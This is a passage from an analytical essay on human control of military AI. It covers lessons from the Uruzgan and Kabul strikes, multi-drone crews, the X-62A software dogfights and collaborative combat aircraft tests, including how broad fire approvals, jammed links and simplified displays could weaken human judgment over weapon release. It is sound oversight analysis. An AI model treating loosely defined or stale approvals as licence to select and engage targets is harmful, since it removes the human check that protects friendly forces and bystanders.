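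He still wants a person to make the decision because he believes AI cannot judge intent in close ground combat. The Uruzgan strike is awkward evidence for that view, since the people involved misjudged intent. But Cowan judged it correctly from the same video after a few minutes' thought, so the failure was not simply a limit of human judgment.

The other reading is that a faster machine would have acted on the same misread evidence, with fewer chances for people to stop it. At 05:34 the Uruzgan vehicles were still driving towards the troops, intercepted calls suggested an attack, and the crew and analysts thought they had seen a rifle. Software that treated this evidence as sufficient could have recommended a strike while the gunship was still overhead. During the three-hour delay, there were reports of children, the vehicles turned west and the lawyer gave advice. People failed to use any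 of these chances to stop the strike, but an immediate strike would have removed most of them.

Both readings can be right because they concern different tasks. The cases support automating the passing of information much more strongly than automating the decision to fire, but designers would still have to make sure that the software passes on doubts as readily as warnings. A system that drew a box around every possible rifle but left mentions of children in a chat room would have made matters worse at Uruzgan, particularly because people tend to accept labels presented as certain.

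Extra time does not by itself prevent misidentification. Before the Kabul strike, the team had most of a day to assess the target, but they apparently became more certain of their mistaken identification.

### Wrong strikes that the chain prevented

Investigators study strikes that killed people later identified as civilians. There is usually no investigation when the chain of approval stops a bad strike, so investigators cannot tell from case files how often the chain works. Suppose they confirm five wrongful strikes. The chain might have stopped five out of ten (half) or 495 out of 500 (99 percent), and the five case files would look the same either way.

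Public figures on strikes do not show how well human oversight works. Geographical Imaginations quotes US Central Command figures that put the number of weapons released by remotely piloted aircraft in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2011 at 827. That total does not count the occasions when a crew, a controller or a lawyer refused a strike. It also excludes the Uruzgan strike, because helicopters fired the weapons. The same essay cites a study that found drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. Worse oversight could explain the difference, but so could the targets each kind of aircraft attacked.

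Holder asks governments to release transcripts and video from ordinary operations, including those in which nothing went wrong. Records of abandoned strikes that include who objected and why would be even more useful. An air force could then see whether objections usually come from the crew, the analysts or the lawyers, and how long they take to reach the commander. It would find it harder to judge how many objections were right, because it seldom learns who was in a vehicle it let go.

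## Flight tests of autonomous aircraft under human command

In both Uruzgan and Kabul, a full crew had one aircraft to manage and hours to do it. The US Air Force now wants one person to direct several aircraft, often while flying a jet, and has been flight-testing parts of this since the 2000s. Almost all public information about these tests comes from the Air Force or the manufacturers, who choose which flights to announce. Their accounts are good evidence that something worked at least once, but they seldom include failure rates.

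### One crew with several Predators or Reapers

The first attempts changed the staffing more than the aircraft. In the 2000s the Air Force tried a Predator control station from which one pilot could look after up to four aircraft, each with its own sensor operator. This arrangement suits only quiet missions, and planners in 2014 still limited such crews to them. A strike takes the pilot's full attention, so another pilot has to be free to take over the other aircraft.

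The saving in pilots is therefore smaller than it looks. Suppose each of four aircraft needs a pilot to itself 20 percent of the time, at random. The chance that two or more need one at the same moment is:

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.18

One pilot would not be enough for almost a fifth of the flight. The actual share would probably be higher, because aircraft supporting the same battle tend to be busy at the same time.

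Air Force Special Operations Command tried again in December 2023 with newer software. *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* (Givens) describes how a single crew at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers through one interface. Crews have historically controlled one aircraft at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Atomics (2024), which makes the Reaper, reported a second demonstration in which a Reaper launched a smaller drone. Neither the command nor the company reported that the crew fired a weapon or followed a target.

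The command has a five-phase plan. It starts by replacing the fixed control stations with a portable system. One crew would then control several Reapers, then several types of aircraft, and then whole formations from mobile sites. The last phase would combine drones with ground, cyber and space forces in new units. Givens writes that the 2023 demonstrations validated many of the capabilities in the first three phases.

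That seems too much to conclude from a few demonstrations. The trial showed that one station can send the right commands to three Reapers. But a standard crew has only one sensor operator, who can closely watch only one of the three video feeds at a time, and a Reaper is useful mostly because someone is watching its feed. The plan makes more sense if software watches the other two, though the crew would then again rely on software to notice what matters.

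### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that machine-learning software had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots aboard could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

The work grew out of a 2020 contest in which a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no pilot has. To move from the simulator to a real aircraft, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They started with defensive set-ups and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

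If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot on the loop could stop software that was slowly drifting out of bounds, but could hardly have saved the jet from a sudden wrong turn at that distance. Much of the protection must have come from the rules on separation and from limits that engineers had set in advance.

DARPA did not disclose who won. Nobody fired a real weapon, and the opponent was a known aircraft agreed in advance, so the flights tested manoeuvring but not the choice of a target. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024, and the Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. An hour of skilful flying is weak support for that, because a program can be excellent at manoeuvring behind another aircraft and still be poor at identifying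 whose it is.

The X-62A has since used an infrared search pod to intercept a T-38 trainer acting as an enemy aircraft, according to the defence news site TWZ. This is a step towards software that can find its own opponent.

### How a pilot gives a wingman an order

Unlike the X-62A's safety pilots, a pilot working with a CCA can give it orders. The fullest public list of such orders comes from a February 2026 test at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for CCA. The pilot could order tactical manoeuvres, move waypoints, set up a combat air patrol and have the MQ-20 engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026).

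A combat air patrol means holding in an area, ready to intercept whatever comes. Ordering one would go roughly like this:

1. The pilot picks the aircraft and the task on a cockpit display and marks the area.
2. The display turns this into a short message, which the data link carries to the aircraft.
3. Software aboard the aircraft plans the route, height and speed within its fuel and safety limits, and flies the plan.
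4. The aircraft sends back its position and status, and the pilot monitors it and can change or cancel the task.

Steps 1 and 2 take the pilot a few seconds, while steps 3 and 4 may last half an hour. The arrangement is appealing because it requires little of the pilot's time, but most of the flight then follows from choices the pilot did not make.

The four kinds of order leave very different amounts for the software to decide. It decides almost nothing when a human moves a waypoint, and it chooses the route on a patrol. Under an order to engage, it could choose the angle of approach, when to fire and perhaps which weapon to use. The order might include permission to fire, or the aircraft might have to request permission once in position. General Atomics credits the software with using its own sensors "to make independent decisions", but does not specify which decisions, and the company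 reported no missile launch.

### Wingmen flown so far

The main public flights in which people directed wingman-type aircraft are these:

| Date | Aircraft | What the people did | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | An F-16C and an F-15E, with two XQ-58As each | Fighter pilots controlled the XQ-58As in an air combat training scenario | No launch reported |
| October 2025 | An F-22 and one MQ-20 | The pilot commanded by tablet | No launch reported; the mission was hypothetical |
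| February 2026 | An F-22 and one MQ-20 | The pilot sent the four kinds of order above | No launch reported |
| April 2026 | The YFQ-44A | Ground operators sent orders from a laptop | Inert missiles |
| July 2026 | The YFQ-44A | An operator held the decision to fire | Real missile, digital target |
| October 2026 | An F-22 and one YFQ-44A | The pilot gave high-level directives | Simulated combat tasks |
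| November 2026 | The YFQ-42A | An operator held the decision to fire | Real missile, digital target |
| December 2026 | Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As, with crewed fighters | Large exercise, just beginning | No results yet |

Neither the service nor the companies explained who would have approved a shot during the flights without a launch. Testers could have learned a lot about approval without using a missile, by logging when the software generated a request to fire, what the pilot saw and how long the pilot took to respond. They may well have collected this data, but they have not published it.

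The 2025 Eglin flights, in which a pilot had two wingmen, are the only ones in the table for which the source gives a number greater than one. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, writes for the Air Force Research Laboratory that the flight reduced pilot workload and improved awareness, but she gives no measurements and doesn't make clear what the comparison is. Two wingmen must add some work for a pilot who would otherwise have none, though they could well reduce it for one who would otherwise have to do all three aircraft's jobs. The choice of fighters could have made an interesting experiment, since the F-15E has a second crew member who could run the wingmen while the pilot flies, but no public source compares the two fighters.

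General Atomics paid for the 21 October 2025 flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range while competing for the CCA production contract, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*. The company announced the flight as the Dubai Airshow opened. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, then said it had "led and orchestrated" the flight and praised its "simple and intuitive interfaces" (Lockheed Martin, 2025).

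People at both companies had earlier been less enthusiastic about tablets. Michael Atwood of General Atomics had flown in a jet with one and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, thought a touchscreen might be the quickest way to start experimenting but perhaps not the best long-term interface. These remarks are more credible than the praise, because a manufacturer has little to gain from criticizing its own demonstrations. They also suggest that a successful tablet test is weak evidence about the cockpit that pilots will eventually get.

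### From prototypes to production

The Air Force's first two CCA types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, where the Y marks a prototype. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, Anduril executive Jason Levin recalled the YFQ-44A taking off, flying its mission and landing after "a single push of a button" in October 2025. The human role during the flight was small, but someone had decided the mission beforehand. Military Times (2026) reported a longer test in which the YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

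In February 2026 the makers announced that the YFQ-44A had switched autonomy software in flight, doing some tasks under Shield AI's Hivemind and others under Anduril's own Lattice, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). This lets the Air Force buy software separately from aircraft and replace a program that performs poorly. But an operator who has learned over months how a wingman behaves under one program may have to start again with the next, although the aircraft looks the same from outside. Two programs might turn for home at different fuel levels, or interpret "hold here" differently. The operator's display should at least show clearly which program is flying the aircraft.

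The squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit, which Air Combat Command set up in 2024, is working out how to use CCA in combat. In April 2026, its airmen flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards for about a week. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's commander stressed that each sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control. The airmen used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight. The aircraft carried inert missiles, and the ground crew was a handful of maintainers with a few days of training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

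Trials by ordinary operators test a control system better than flights by its developers, who know its weaknesses and avoid them. Ordinary operators quickly find the confusing menus. But these operators were volunteers of a sort, in a unit that exists to make collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) work, and the trials took place on a range with no enemy. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, defended the early start by arguing that an 85 percent solution today beats a perfect one that never arrives. That argument is sensible for a maintenance laptop, but whether it is sensible for weapon control depends on which 15 percent is missing.

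On 16 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both types into production. It also gave Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI options to produce the mission software, starting with the first of two six-month competitive phases (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). At that point no CCA had fired a missile, and no F-22 had directed a CCA in flight. That summer, crewed fighters flew beside both types but did not control them.

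The Air Force committed to buying the wingmen before it had seen a fighter pilot lead one, which suggests that it did not consider the human part of the system the main risk. It had some grounds for confidence, since F-22 pilots had already directed the MQ-20, and the software and cockpit display could still be changed after the aircraft were ordered.

In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft in flight for the first time. The pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the software carried them out with hard manoeuvring and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft, so never had to divide attention between wingmen.

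*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, Hivemind flew CCAs in formation for the first time and had them practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Wingmen that coordinate among themselves would let a pilot give one order to a group, which could save a great deal of work, but the pilot may not know which of them is about to do what. Nobody can check a target by sight at that range, either.

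Four CCAs then flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused heavily on networks and command. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, assume that crewed aircraft escorted them because of the civil rules on uncrewed flight. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise their largest evaluation so far. It is the first time the Air Force has put its CCAs into an attack alongside a mixed force of older and newer fighters, although the Experimental Operations Unit worked with Australia's MQ-28 at a large Pacific exercise earlier in the year.

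Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, expected the exercise to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA" and to answer technical questions, such as whether the button for "target" works. Pilots who come to trust the controls because the buttons work could easily extend that trust to the aircraft's judgment about targets, even though the two are separate.

### A real missile and a digital target

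The YFQ-44A fired its first missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *General Atomics*. The missile was an AIM-120, a radar-guided weapon for use against aircraft, and its target was virtual. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, testers had first used inert missiles to see how the aircraft handled while carrying them, then checked in a simulated environment that it executed an operator's commands precisely.

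The YFQ-42A did the same in November from an internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was also digital. Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar aircraft, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

A digital target is a reasonable choice for a first shot because it is cheap and safe, and it still lets testers check whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and whether a person's command to fire reaches the weapon. It does not test identification, because the testers created the target and no operator had to consider whether it was an airliner. Two launches are also very few. Even if both worked, they would be weak evidence of reliability, since a true failure rate as high as 78 percent would still produce two successes 5 percent of the time if the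 launches were independent.

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July shot, it promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It said that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that CCA can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

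These statements are consistent if a pilot approves a shot at one particular fighter and the software only closes the distance, chooses when to fire and launches the weapon. If a pilot instead approves any fighter of a certain type in a certain block of sky, the CCA selects its own targets and counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. An official could still describe this as a human decision to release weapons within parameters that a pilot had defined. How much the pledge limits the CCA depends almost entirely on how narrow those parameters must be, which the Air Force has not published.

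### What happens when the link is jammed

No operator can keep command of an aircraft "at all times" if an enemy can cut the link. A CCA could stay under a kind of command by following its last orders, but nobody could correct them. That leaves the Air Force with three options for weapons:

- The CCA holds fire until the link returns. This keeps the pledge, and gives an enemy with a good jammer a way to disarm every CCA in the area.
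- It may finish an attack that a person had already approved on a particular target. The Air Force quoted this rule from Pentagon policy in 2015.
- It may attack new targets that match a description. This would be more useful in a jammed sky, and it would break the pledge in any ordinary reading.

Letting a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) act on an approval given before its link dropped seems the natural compromise, but it works only if approvals expire, because one can go out of date while the link is down. For example, a pilot might approve a shot at an enemy fighter, the link might drop, and 20 seconds later a friendly jet might be confused with the target. The CCA would hold fire if the approval lasted 10 seconds but might shoot if it lasted two minutes.

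Designers would be under steady pressure to lengthen the time limit on an approval. If a CCA typically needs 40 seconds to reach a firing position, a 10-second approval would nearly always lapse first, and pilots would complain that the aircraft never fires. The right limit also depends on the target, because a radar site changes little in two minutes, while a dogfight changes every few seconds. Setting the limit means deciding how much risk to friendly forces and bystanders is acceptable, and it would be odd to leave that decision to the software's developers.

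Better links make the problem rarer. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 through low-orbit satellites, which gives orders a second route if an enemy jams the direct one. The Air Force could also test a lost link quite cheaply by approving a shot at a digital target, cutting the link before launch and seeing whether the CCA does what the rules require. When it announced the July shot, it described a check that the aircraft obeys an operator's commands but did not mention one on what the aircraft does when the commands stop.

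### How many wingmen, and how much to show

Flight tests are well behind the ambitions for CCAs. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, and that it is unclear what the Air Force now expects. The pilots at Eglin had two stand-ins each, and the F-22 pilot in October had one CCA. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032.

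Commanding eight CCAs is a much heavier job for the pilot than commanding three. If each CCA needs a decision every two minutes, and each decision takes 10 seconds, three CCAs take up 25 percent of the pilot's time and eight take up 67 percent. In the fan-out experiments, performance started to fall at about that level, even though the operators weren't also flying a jet. For eight CCAs to take up no more of the pilot's time than three, the software would have to need help less than half as often.

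At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that once the Air Force has connected everything, it risks "drowning people in the data" if it is not careful. The Air Force had ordered the aircraft five months earlier and still had to solve this problem. Cropsey also said that the load on operators in general is already overwhelming them.

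Cropsey proposes a simple interface on a complex system, like a phone's. He thinks somebody making lethal decisions in combat should find the decision "largely intuitive". He is surely right that a pilot cannot read sensor logs in a dogfight. But the comparison is slightly uncomfortable, because a phone can hide its workings only when its user seldom has to judge whether it is mistaken and a wrong guess does little harm. A pilot approving a missile shot is there partly to catch the system's errors. A display that made every shot look obvious would be pleasant to use, but it would make those errors harder to see.

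Cropsey also wants the trial and error to happen in simulators before anyone risks a life. This is a good plan, and it means the Air Force probably has, or soon will have, much better data on pilots' mistakes than its test-flight announcements contain. Publishing even a few figures, such as how often pilots cancelled an order or approved a shot at the wrong target, would help outsiders more than announcing another first flight.

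Pilots seem to want less information as they get used to the aircraft. Helfrich recalled that the first pilots wanted to see every detail and control everything the CCA did. Seck quotes him describing their later attitude as "Nah, I don't need to see that". Helfrich offered this as a sign of growing acceptance. The change may be healthy, since a pilot who insists on watching the fuel flow of four wingmen will have little attention left for the enemy.

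When pilots say they need less information, the reason could be justified trust in the aircraft, but it could equally be complacency. The two look the same when the aircraft does what it should and the extra information turns out not to matter. The pilots' reports also come from tests with simulated targets and no jamming. Designers can reasonably rely on these reports when deciding whether to remove fuel flow and engine temperature, but they should be slower to remove information that would show a target label is doubtful, even if pilots go whole exercises without looking at it.
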